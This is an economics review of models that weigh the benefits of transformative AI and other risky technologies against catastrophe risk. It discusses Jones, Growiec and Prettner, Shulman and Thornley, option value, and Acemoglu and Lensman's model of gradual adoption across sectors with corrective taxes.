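For illustration, suppose p₁ is 0.8 and the others are 0.5. The chance of doom is then 30 percent. There is a 10 percent chance of what they call "cornucopia", in which a friendly AI runs a very fast-growing economy, and a 60 percent chance of slower growth with humans still in charge. They assume that growth can explode only after an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow it down. This requirement, which Jones's models don't have, makes the good outcome harder to reach without risking doom.

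Growiec and Prettner's main case assumes η = 2, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover. On these assumptions, society should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, development would be justified only if extinction were at least 379 years away. If the danger kept rising with consumption, society should never develop transformative AI. With logarithmic utility, they find that an immediate extinction risk of 45 percent would be acceptable.

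Jones's comparable figure at η = 2 is about 1 in 14, compared with Growiec and Prettner's 1 in 100,000. The gap comes mostly from the value each places on life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which utility is zero, and their published results are consistent with a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence. At η = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones uses six years, based on standard estimates of the value of life. Putting six into Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk to about 8 percent. Their strictest result is therefore weak evidence about real attitudes to risk. Their logarithmic results are closer to Jones's because the same starting point then makes a year of life worth only about 11 years of consumption.

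Growiec and Prettner also estimate what society would pay for safety. Even with logarithmic utility, it would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it sounds, since at 30 percent growth people would be back at their old level of consumption in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner don't model how much safety the money would buy, as Jones does, so a government can't use their figure to decide how much to spend. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, and cite an estimate that it spent about $50 million in 2020.

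### Whose welfare counts

Jones's spending model gives no weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley defend this choice as a basis for policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The programme includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the programme to lower the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points and to cost less than $400 billion.

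Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. The programme therefore passes the test even on assumptions chosen to count against it, and on those the paper considers more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

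*Longtermists*, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that this leaves out most of what is at stake, because extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, explains the underlying disagreement, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the *total view*, a world with more happy lives is better, so extinction destroys enormous value. On a strict *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. He also objects to discounting them at ordinary rates, since at 5 percent a year one life today outweighs 8 billion lives in 500 years.

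Shulman and Thornley argue that a government couldn't act on the total view, because the view would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley don't try to refute the view itself, but they think governments would lose little by adopting only the precautions that pass ordinary cost-benefit analysis. These include the best precautions, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. Diminishing returns are plausible for measures like these, but less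 certain for a measure such as halting a technology, which could be both very expensive and very effective.

Caring about future generations doesn't always favour caution either. In Jones's first paper, if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves mortality, a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent. That figure is fragile because it assumes a combined discount rate of just 0.05 percent and a population that grows forever. In another example, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. But Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. On the total view, they would have good reason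 to, because the surviving 90 percent could have descendants.

### Working with guesses

All these calculations use probabilities that nobody has measured. Growiec and Prettner list experts' guesses about the probability of AI doom, which range from zero to almost 100 percent. Shulman and Thornley rely on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over a century, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use. Their claim that the programme would prevent 0.1 percentage points of risk is also a judgement.

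Deciding whether to build a dangerous AI is still hard even though a regulator needs only a threshold and not an exact probability. At η = 2, Jones's threshold lies between about 5 and 30 percent, depending on how AI affects wealth and health, and serious guesses of the risk fall on both sides of it. Prevention is much easier to justify. Even on Shulman and Thornley's unfavourable assumptions, counting only Americans alive today, their programme pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.08 percentage points.

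The pandemic part of the programme depends least on guesswork. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost. There is no such record for AI, so estimates of what to spend on it vary widely. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, while under Jones's baseline the United States would spend about $12 billion a day.

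## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Jones didn't model the option of waiting, but two earlier papers had explained why it can be valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness that can't be restored when nobody yet knows how much people will later value it. Leaving the land alone has an extra value, called the *option value*, because the owner can still decide after learning more. A simple cost-benefit analysis misses this value. Henry (1974) made a similar argument in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

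### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a gain of 1 in each of two periods. It has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case the second period brings a loss of 15 instead of the gain. At the end of the first period, the planner learns whether it is harmful, even if no one has used it. The planner does not discount the future.

| Policy | First period | Second period, if harmless | Second period, if harmful | Expected total |
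|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 1 | 1 | −15 | 0.4 |
| Wait for the news | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Adopt with a way back | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |

A planner who ignores the news she will receive would adopt irreversibly now. She would see no value in waiting, because adopting in the second period without news has an expected value of −0.6. Accounting for the news raises the value of waiting from zero to 0.9. This increase is the option value, and it exceeds the 0.4 she can get by committing now.

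Economists often call this *quasi-option value* to distinguish it from an older kind of option value that depends on people disliking risk. The planner in the example is risk-neutral, since she cares only about the expected total, but waiting still helps her because the news can change her decision. If everyone already knew that the second period would bring a loss of exactly 0.6, adopting irreversibly would still be worth 0.4, but she would have nothing to learn by waiting and should adopt at once.

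The result also depends on the chance of harm, because the prospect of learning more changes the planner's first-period decision only if that chance is between 1 in 15 and 1 in 8. Below that range, she should adopt immediately even if she can't reverse the decision, and above it, she should refuse to commit even if she expects to learn nothing.

### A way back is worth more than a delay

Waiting raises the expected total by 0.5, while being able to reverse adoption raises it by 1.5. Both avoid the loss of 15, but waiting gives up the first period's gain, and nine times out of ten the technology turns out to be harmless. A regulator worried about irreversibility should therefore ask whether she can make adoption reversible before considering a delay. For example, she might require hospitals that adopt an AI system to keep enough trained staff to work without it.

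Acting now with the option to reverse the decision can be better than waiting, even if keeping that option lowers the payoff or reversal sometimes fails. In the example, it is worth giving up as much as 1 unit of payoff to keep the option. If keeping it doesn't lower the payoff, reversal only has to work more than a third of the time.

Being able to reverse a decision helps only if the reversal works before the damage happens. The example makes this easy, because the warning comes a full period before the harm. If a virus leaks from a laboratory, the first clear warning may be the outbreak itself. Being able to reverse the decision would then be worth very little, but waiting could still help if safer experiments revealed the danger in the meantime.

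### What a delay can destroy

Delay also causes irreversible losses. Patients who die while regulators delay a medicine are a permanent loss, as is the output that people would have produced with a useful machine. The OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible too. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites Charles Kolstad's example of a society that invests in pollution control, then learns that the pollution does little damage and can't instantly turn the equipment back into money.

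A rule may also outlast the reason for it. Companies that make the older technology have an interest in keeping a temporary ban, and Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that precaution can become a cover for protectionism. Even if the regulator lifts the ban, the engineers who worked on the banned technology may have retired by then and its suppliers may have closed.

These possibilities can reverse the ranking in the example. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the news arrives in time. If it arrives and is good, there is a 60 percent chance that the regulator lifts the ban and an industry is still able to use the technology. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38, slightly less than the 0.4 from adopting irreversibly.

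Irreversible harm is therefore not enough to make waiting the best choice. Someone has to say what news the delay should produce and which decision it could change. The losses that the news would prevent, weighted by their probability, must then exceed the gains forgone during the delay and the expected cost of anything the delay destroys. If people can discover the harm only by using the technology, waiting is worth nothing in this example. (Learning of that kind has its own section later.)

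### When the prospect of learning favours boldness

The planner in the example has to adopt the technology fully or not at all. In practice people can use most technologies a little or a lot, in which case the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour caution. The economist Larry Epstein published a general test for when it does in 1980, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it.

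The example illustrates the idea behind it. Without news, a planner who has committed herself expects to lose 0.6 in the second period, compared with a planner who can still refuse. With news, there is a 90 percent chance that she loses nothing by having committed, because she would have adopted anyway, and a 10 percent chance that she loses 15, so her average loss is 1.5. The prospect of learning therefore raises her expected loss from 0.6 to 1.5, which is more than the first period's gain.

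Epstein's test applies this reasoning to choices about how much of the technology to use. The effect of using slightly more today on later welfare depends on what the planner comes to believe. Better information spreads her later beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the effect is a *concave* function of those beliefs (its graph bends downwards), this spreading lowers the average effect, and she should use less today, whereas she should use more if the graph bends upwards.

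Gollier and his coauthors study a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage proportional to the total amount people have used. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it. The society that expects to learn more can adjust its use later, so on average it expects to be better off, which makes restraint today less urgent. But its future is also more variable, because it will use more after good news than after bad.

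How much this variability matters depends on *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. Prudence is different from risk aversion, which is a dislike of the gamble itself. Holding back on a toxic product is a form of saving, and Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of better information justifies more of it if

P ≥ 2A

Here P = −v‴/v″ measures prudence and A = −v″/v′ measures risk aversion, where v is the utility function. The condition determines the answer when the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. In other cases, either answer is possible unless the utility function belongs to one special family.

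With the utility functions from the last two sections, a society that expects to learn more should use less of the product now only if η is below 1. At η = 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference. At η = 2, the value used in many of the earlier calculations, the society should use *more* of the product now.

These results change if society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In a simulation with the equivalent of η = 0.5, introducing information that would move the probability of high damage from 50 percent to either 30 or 70 percent cut first-period use from 10 to 4. Use fell to less than 2 when society also couldn't remove the stock. With the equivalent of η = 2 and the same restriction, better information sometimes lowered first-period use and sometimes raised it.

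Narain and colleagues object that P ≥ 2A is sufficient for caution but not necessary. They are right that irreversibility can still favour caution in a particular case that fails this condition. But Epstein's theorem also gives a condition under which learning justifies greater use, and the toxic product meets it at η = 2 as long as society can always cut the stock as far as it wants. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly finds that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had thought, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between dates, which on the standard utility function means a high η.

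The argument for waiting because scientists will soon know more is therefore strongest when adoption is all or nothing and irreversible. It is a much weaker reason to restrict a product that people can easily cut back on later.

### Catastrophes that depend on a stock

In the models so far, the planner learns how dangerous the technology is but cannot change that danger. In an older group of models, her choices affect the chance of disaster. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) models a society that uses nuclear energy and accumulates radioactive waste. The waste does no harm until it passes a randomly varying threshold, above which wellbeing falls to zero.

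Ordinary pollution models usually have a single best long-run level of pollution, but Cropper's model can have one, several or none. It can have several because, once the stock of waste is past the most likely threshold, each extra unit adds less to the danger than the one before, so a small cleanup achieves little. Whether a society should aim for low or high pollution may therefore depend on how much waste it already has.

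Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied an irreversible catastrophe whose risk may rise with pollution. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, explain why models of this type give no clear answer about whether such a threat makes the best policy more cautious.

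A society that may not survive has less reason to invest in its future, because a constant hazard rate adds to the discount rate, as the death rate did in Jones's second model. With a discount rate of 2 percent, a 3 percent yearly hazard of total collapse cuts the present value of $100 of cleaner air fifty years from now from about $37 to about $8. But restraint can also lower the hazard itself, which has the opposite effect.

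Suppose society can use a technology on a small scale, gaining 1 a year with an annual hazard of 1 percent, or on a large scale, gaining 1.5 a year with an annual hazard of 4 percent. If the planner adds the hazard to a discount rate of 2 percent, the small scale is worth 1/0.03, or about 33, and the large scale is worth 1.5/0.06, or 25. She therefore chooses the small scale, although she would choose the large one if neither were dangerous.

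If she faces a further 4 percent hazard from a source she can't control, the small scale is worth 1/0.07, or about 14.3, and the large scale is worth 1.5/0.10, or 15. She switches to the large scale, although the world has become more dangerous. A government whose own restraint hardly affects the total danger faces a similar temptation.

The answer also depends on what the disaster leaves behind. In Polasky and colleagues' example of a fishery, the fish may die out, or they may survive but reproduce more slowly. The threat changes the best policy as follows.

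| Disaster | Harvesting doesn't affect its probability | Harvesting makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The fish die out | Harvest more | Could be either |
| The fish survive but reproduce more slowly | No change | Harvest less |

The "no change" result is specific to the model that produced it. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, the disaster makes existing pollution more harmful, so having less of it beforehand reduces the damage afterwards. This is a reason for caution even if nobody can change the disaster's probability. If the hazard rises steeply enough with pollution, society should keep pollution lower before the disaster than it would after one. Total collapse is different because society loses only the future benefits it would otherwise have enjoyed, and those are smaller when it is already heavily polluted.

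According to Engström and Gars (2019), whether a threat calls for precaution can also depend on assumptions about risk aversion. Human extinction belongs in the top row of the table, where the models can favour either caution or boldness. The case for caution is more consistent for disasters such as a reactor meltdown or a pandemic, whose survivors would have to live with the contamination or the virus.

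## Acemoglu and Lensman's model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman also treat adoption as all or nothing and possibly irreversible, but only within each sector of the economy. Society can therefore adopt the new technology in some sectors while waiting in others, and the planner has to decide how quickly it should spread.

### The economy and the disaster

The economy has a very large number of sectors, such as banking, farming and education. Each uses either an old technology, O, or a new one, N. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where Q_O and Q_N are the quality of each technology and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The old technology improves at rate g_O and the new one at a faster rate, g_N.

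With probability μ, the new technology has many harmful uses, which become known all at once in what Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. They mention disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years.

From then on, each sector using the new technology suffers damage of δQ_N a year. The damage rises with Q_N because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, and δ is larger in some sectors than in others. Each of these sectors would now switch back to the old technology if it could, but with probability η it is stuck with the new one and its damage forever. (This η is not the risk aversion denoted by η in earlier sections.)

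In the model, the disaster arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, so delaying adoption can't prevent it. Delay only limits how many sectors are using the technology when the disaster happens.

As in the earlier example of five quiet stages, the planner becomes more optimistic as long as nothing happens. In continuous time, Bayes's rule gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, for example, μ falls to about 8.4 percent after 20 quiet years.

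### When a sector should switch

The planner discounts the future at a rate ρ and cares only about expected output minus expected damage. She should let a sector use the new technology if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector produces this year. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck when the disaster strikes. It multiplies the current chance per year of the disaster (μλ) by the chance that the sector is then stuck (η) and by what a stuck sector loses (the square brackets). A stuck sector loses the output it would have produced with the old technology, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the output of the new one. Both losses continue forever and grow, so the formula divides each by the discount rate minus its growth rate. For example, at a discount rate of 4 percent, $1 a year growing at 2 percent is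 worth $50 today.

Suppose the damage in a sector would be three times output (δ = 3 and α = 1), with g_N at 2.6 percent and the other values from the paper's numerical example. With the old technology's output set at 100, the new technology would produce 20 more after 30 years without a disaster, but the expected loss would be 29, so the sector should wait. After 40 such years, the gain would be 27 and the expected loss 19, so the sector should switch.

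This version of the condition assumes damage is at least as large as output (δ ≥ α), so every sector that can switch back after a disaster should do so. If no disaster comes, every sector eventually adopts, because μ keeps falling while the new technology's lead keeps growing.

When α and η are the same in every sector, the condition reduces to a single cutoff, the *damage threshold* L:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)]

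Here q is the natural logarithm of Q_N/Q_O, the new technology's lead. Under the paper's Proposition 1, sectors with δ below L should adopt and the rest should wait, so the least dangerous sectors go first. By the same proposition, for a given belief and lead, the threshold L is lower if the disaster arrives faster or the old technology grows faster.

### How slow is slow?

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with numbers for AI. They set g_O at 2 percent, the usual growth rate of rich countries, and ρ at 4 percent, to match a risk-free interest rate of 4 percent. They use 2.6 and 3.8 percent for g_N, based on a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. They assume that the two technologies start out equally good and that damage is uniformly distributed across sectors, from one to five times output. They also assume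 that half of the sectors that adopt would be stuck after a disaster, and that the average wait for a disaster is 20 years.

The initial 20 percent chance of disaster comes from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled this figure to include lesser misuses.

The next table shows the share of sectors that should have adopted the technology after a given number of quiet years. The figures are calculated from the formula for L, and the 3 percent column is added to the paper's two cases.

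| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Adoption, g_N = 2.6% | Adoption, g_N = 3% | Adoption, g_N = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 11% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 40% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 92% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman report full adoption after about 40 years at 2.6 percent growth and after almost 60 years at 3.8 percent. The formula gives 43 and 59 years.

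At 2.6 percent growth, no sector should use the new technology for the first 18 years. At 3.8 percent, 70 percent of sectors should still be waiting in year 40, even though the new technology is by then twice as good as the old one and the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen to 3.3 percent.

Adoption also speeds up over time, even though the planner's belief changes ever more slowly. This is because the threshold depends on 1/μ. Once μ is small, it falls by nearly 5 percent a year, so 1/μ grows exponentially at about 5 percent a year.

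Proposition 3 gives the exact condition for this acceleration. Once the new technology is more productive than the old one, adoption accelerates if the difference between their growth rates is below a limit that rises without bound over time. Adoption therefore accelerates eventually, but not necessarily at first. Acemoglu and Lensman had this inequality the wrong way round in their 2023 working paper. Its abstract also called the best path "gradual and convex", which the published version changed to "typically convex".

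### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

The paper's most surprising result is that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. We can return to the sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times output, after 40 years without one, and count the old technology's output as 100.

| Growth of the new technology | Gain from using it this year | Expected loss |
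|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 27 | 19 |
| 3.8% | 105 | 172 |

Faster growth makes the gain about four times larger and the expected loss about nine times larger. The damage in a stuck sector grows along with the technology, so at 3.8 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, the present value of future damage falls by only 0.2 percent a year. Waiting another few years also gives up relatively little of the technology's value, because most of that value lies far in the future.

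Early on, though, faster growth increases adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. At 3.8 percent growth, the first sectors should adopt in about year 9, and adoption stays higher than in the 2.6 percent case until about year 22. Proposition 2 shows that there is always a date after which slightly faster growth means less adoption, and that this date comes earlier the faster the technology is already growing.

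At 2.6 percent growth, that date is around year 250, too late to matter because every sector should have adopted by year 43. Raising growth slightly from 2.6 percent therefore increases adoption throughout the transition. In the table above, adoption in year 30 rises from 29 to 40 percent as growth goes from 2.6 to 3 percent, then falls to 14 percent at 3.8 percent. With these parameters, the paradox appears only when growth is fairly close to the discount rate.

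As g_N approaches the discount rate, adoption at any given date falls towards zero. At 3.99 percent growth, only about 6 percent of sectors should have adopted by year 60. At such growth rates, the technology's benefits are almost unlimited if no disaster comes, and a delay hardly reduces them, but the damage in a stuck sector is also almost unlimited.

The results above assume that damage is larger than output. Proposition 4 covers sectors where it is smaller, and there faster growth always means faster adoption. Suppose the damage is half of output. A stuck sector still gets half the value of the new technology, which is more than the old technology provides once the new one is more than twice as good. That takes about 116 years at 2.6 percent growth but only 39 at 3.8 percent. After that, the planner would choose the new technology even if a disaster had happened, so being stuck does no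 harm. Faster growth therefore shortens the period in which being stuck is harmful.

Adoption in these sectors doesn't fall to zero as growth approaches the discount rate, although a planner may still delay adoption in some of them to avoid the temporary loss. Any chance that the damage will be large makes it best to wait longer, even if she expects the damage to be small on average.

### Permanent damage that keeps growing

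The long delays and the growth paradox depend heavily on how the model treats damage after a disaster. It assumes that a stuck sector never escapes, that nobody finds a way to reduce the harm, and that the harm grows at the same rate as the technology. At 2.6 percent growth, half of the present value of this damage comes more than about 50 years after the disaster, and at 3.8 percent, half comes more than 340 years after it. At the higher rate, a planner deciding whether banks should use AI therefore gives great weight to harm centuries away, on the assumption that nobody will have fixed it by then.

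The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with dates calculated from the model's formulas. Only the last change is in the paper's appendix, and the others are variations on it.

| Assumption | Full adoption, g_N = 2.6% | Full adoption, g_N = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | Year 43 | Year 59 |
| Initial chance of disaster is 10%, not 20% | Year 32 | Year 46 |
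| Discount rate is 5%, not 4% | Year 36 | Year 32 |
| Stuck sectors escape after 50 years | Year 34 | Year 25 |
| Damage stays at its initial level | Year 21 | Year 10 |

Halving the chance of disaster brings adoption forward by 11 to 13 years but does not remove the paradox. Each of the last three changes does, in the sense that the faster-growing technology reaches full adoption first. Even 50 years is a long time for a school system or a bank to be unable to drop a harmful product, but assuming 50 years cuts the wait at 3.8 percent growth from 59 years to 25.

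Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) finds that faster growth always speeds up adoption if damage is constant. They argue that damage from AI is more likely to grow with its capabilities, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. This is reasonable for deliberate misuse but less convincing for harm to students' learning, their own example of irreversible adoption, because a chatbot that does a student's homework may already be doing most of the damage it can do. Defences may also improve with the technology, in which case damage would grow more slowly than capability.

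### Growth below the discount rate

The model requires g_N to be below ρ. Otherwise the new technology's future output has an infinite present value, and the planner can't compare one policy with another.

This rules out much of the McKinsey forecast that the example relies on. With a 4 percent discount rate and 2 percent growth from the old technology, the new one can add at most 2 percentage points, but McKinsey's range extends to 3.6. Acemoglu and Lensman say their higher figure, 1.8 points, comes from the middle of the range. The exact midpoint is 2.1, which would give 4.1 percent growth, and the model has no solution at that rate. Jones, and Growiec and Prettner, consider growth rates of 10 and 30 percent a year, which are much further above the model's limit.

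A higher discount rate would allow the model to cover faster growth, but as the table shows, it would also change the results. The paper shows that adoption falls to zero as growth approaches the discount rate from below, but it doesn't cover growth above that rate. The model therefore doesn't imply that a technology promising 10 percent growth calls for even more delay than one promising 3.8 percent.

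### News that arrives without use

The planner also learns about the technology at the same speed no matter how few people use it, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call *learning by waiting*. At 2.6 percent growth, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet the chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20 to about 9 percent in that time.

Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, and they defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That seems right for cyberattacks, which security researchers can attempt on test systems, but wrong for education. Researchers can measure how a chatbot affects a student over a few weeks in a laboratory, but they can't find out how it affects a whole school career unless some students use it for that long.

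As in the two-period example, delay is worth less if people learn about a technology mainly by using it. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that learning from use can even favour faster adoption, as a later section explains. In a 2023 reply to Acemoglu and Lensman, the economist Tyler Cowen likewise argued that early adoption, especially if selective, might help people learn.

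The assumption can also make delay look *less* valuable than it is. If wider use makes a disaster more likely, for instance by giving criminals more systems to attack, then delay reduces the chance of a disaster as well as the number of sectors exposed to it. Acemoglu and Lensman mention both possibilities and leave them for future work. Without knowing which effect is stronger for a given technology, we can't say whether their model recommends too much delay or too little.

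More broadly, Cowen objected that the model takes the risk as given. He would prefer a model in which the risk results from what firms and governments do. For example, a rival country might be less careful, or a central regulator might push development into open-source projects that are harder to monitor. Neither can happen in the model, which has one economy and a planner who makes no mistakes.

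### Risk neutrality

The planner is risk-neutral, like the one in the two-period example, so she delays because of irreversibility, not because she dislikes risk. But the damage in the paper's numerical example is so large that the assumption of risk neutrality matters. Suppose a disaster strikes when every sector has adopted the new technology. Half of the sectors are stuck with it, and the damage from those sectors averages three times their output. If the two technologies were equally good and the economy produced 100 a year, the yearly damage would be 150. By the time of full adoption the new technology is better than the old one, so damage would exceed output by even more.

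Consumption cannot fall below zero. A risk-neutral planner treats a near-total loss of consumption as just a large negative number, but for a risk-averse planner it is the kind of loss that caused the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion could have a first-order effect, as it does in Jones's models and those of Growiec and Prettner.

Risk neutrality also lets the planner consider each sector separately. The condition for banking doesn't depend on how many other sectors have already adopted, because she minds an extra $1 billion of damage equally whether the rest of the economy is healthy or ruined. A risk-averse planner would mind it much more in a ruined economy, so she would have to consider the sectors together, as Martin and Pindyck's planner did with catastrophes. She would probably move slowest in the last and most dangerous sectors,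 where the model's planner moves fastest, but nobody has worked out this version of the model.

### Many sectors or one catastrophe

In the model, a sector that hasn't adopted the new technology suffers no damage, so keeping chatbots out of schools, for example, protects schools whatever banks do. Acemoglu and Lensman note that their results would be the same if each sector had its own disaster instead of one for the whole economy. This setup suits harms such as biased hiring software or failures in automated medical records.

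The model doesn't suit a catastrophe that one user can cause for everyone. If a virus escapes from one laboratory, having refused to work on it doesn't protect the others. In Gan's model of AI, the danger comes from running the most advanced system and from building a more advanced one. A single company could then cause a global loss of control while most of the economy was still using older tools. Choosing which sectors adopt AI first, such as farming before banking, would do little to prevent that.

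This makes the initial 20 percent chance of disaster hard to interpret. It is based on experts' estimates of existential risk, but the model doesn't include existential risk. A planner who used the same model for ordinary misuse alone might start from a much higher or lower figure, and the survey wouldn't help her choose it.

The example also has no heavy tail, since damage in the worst sector is five times output and the planner knows this in advance. If a sector's damage were uncertain but always greater than its output, a risk-neutral planner would need to know only the average damage. With a tail exponent of 1 or less, that average would be infinite, and the sector should never adopt the technology, however many years pass without a disaster. The model would then have the same problem as Weitzman's, because the answer would depend on where one sets the ceiling on losses.

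### Which conclusions survive

Gradual adoption is the model's most robust conclusion. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it still holds when sectors differ simultaneously in how well the new technology suits them, how much damage it would do and how likely they are to be stuck with it. It also holds when damage is small.

The acceleration of adoption is less robust. If sectors differ only in how well the technology suits them, the planner starts with the most suitable sectors, and learning tends to make adoption slow down over time. Acemoglu and Lensman prove this for the special case in which both technologies grow at the same rate and the chance of disaster is already low. The effect of faster growth is the least robust of the three, since it reverses when damage is small or doesn't grow with the technology.

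All of these extensions assume risk neutrality, and none lets the danger or the learning depend on use of the technology. The appendix therefore supports gradual adoption only for a technology whose dangers become known whether or not anyone uses it. The specific delays of 40 and 60 years are much weaker evidence because, as the authors stress, the parameters are very uncertain.

### The model doesn't stop research

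In the model, a planner can delay adoption of the new technology but cannot choose to halt or slow research. The technology improves at the rate g_N from the start, even while no sector uses it, and nobody has to pay for the improvement. A planner who waits 18 years to adopt it therefore still gets 18 years of improvement.

This matters because people have used the paper in arguments about pausing AI. Acemoglu and Lensman introduce it by mentioning calls to slow or pause both development and adoption, and Cowen described it as setting out the assumptions needed to justify slowing AI's progress. But the planner's choices don't affect that progress. Her policy would restrict which industries may use AI, while laboratories continued to train more capable systems. The paper considers taxes and a regulatory sandbox limited to certain sectors, which the next section covers.

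In practice, decades of restricted use would probably slow research too, because AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. The technology would then improve less during the wait, so the benefits of waiting would be smaller than in the model. The potential damage would also grow more slowly.

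## Why firms adopt too fast, and what taxes, liability and bans correct

In most economies, firms decide when to adopt a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore put a firm in each sector of their model. Each firm has the planner's information and discount rate, and differs from the planner only in ignoring damage it does not bear. After a disaster, a sector that is stuck with the new technology does damage of δQ_N a year to society. Its firm bears γQ_N of this, where γ is at most δ, and the rest is an externality.

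### Too early and in the wrong order

The firm's rule for adoption is the planner's rule with γ in place of δ. The firm expects a smaller loss than the planner does, so it adopts sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting γ to the square root of δ. If the damage to society would be four times output, for example, the damage to the firm would be twice output. The figures below, calculated from the model's formulas, show the share of sectors using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

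| Year | Planner, g_N = 2.6% | Firms, g_N = 2.6% | Planner, g_N = 3.8% | Firms, g_N = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |

At 2.6 percent growth, the last firm adopts in about year 31, twelve years before the planner would allow it. The growth paradox applies to firms too (Proposition 5), because they also fear being stuck with a growing loss.

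At 2.6 percent growth, these firms still all wait at least 18 years before adopting the new technology. They wait because the model assumes that the damage a firm itself bears is at least as large as its output, so every firm would want to drop the technology after a disaster. A firm that bore none of the damage would adopt as soon as the new technology was better, which in this example is almost immediately, and would keep using it after the disaster.

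Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Suppose δ is 5 for social media and 2 for hospitals, while γ is 1.2 for social media and 1.9 for hospitals, which lose patients and lawsuits when they harm people. At 2.6 percent growth, the planner would let hospitals adopt in year 29 and social media in year 43. Without regulation, hospitals would adopt in year 28, one year early. Social media, the more dangerous sector, would adopt first, in year 21, which is 22 years too early.

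### The corrective tax

A tax can make up the difference between private and social damage. For each sector it should be

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

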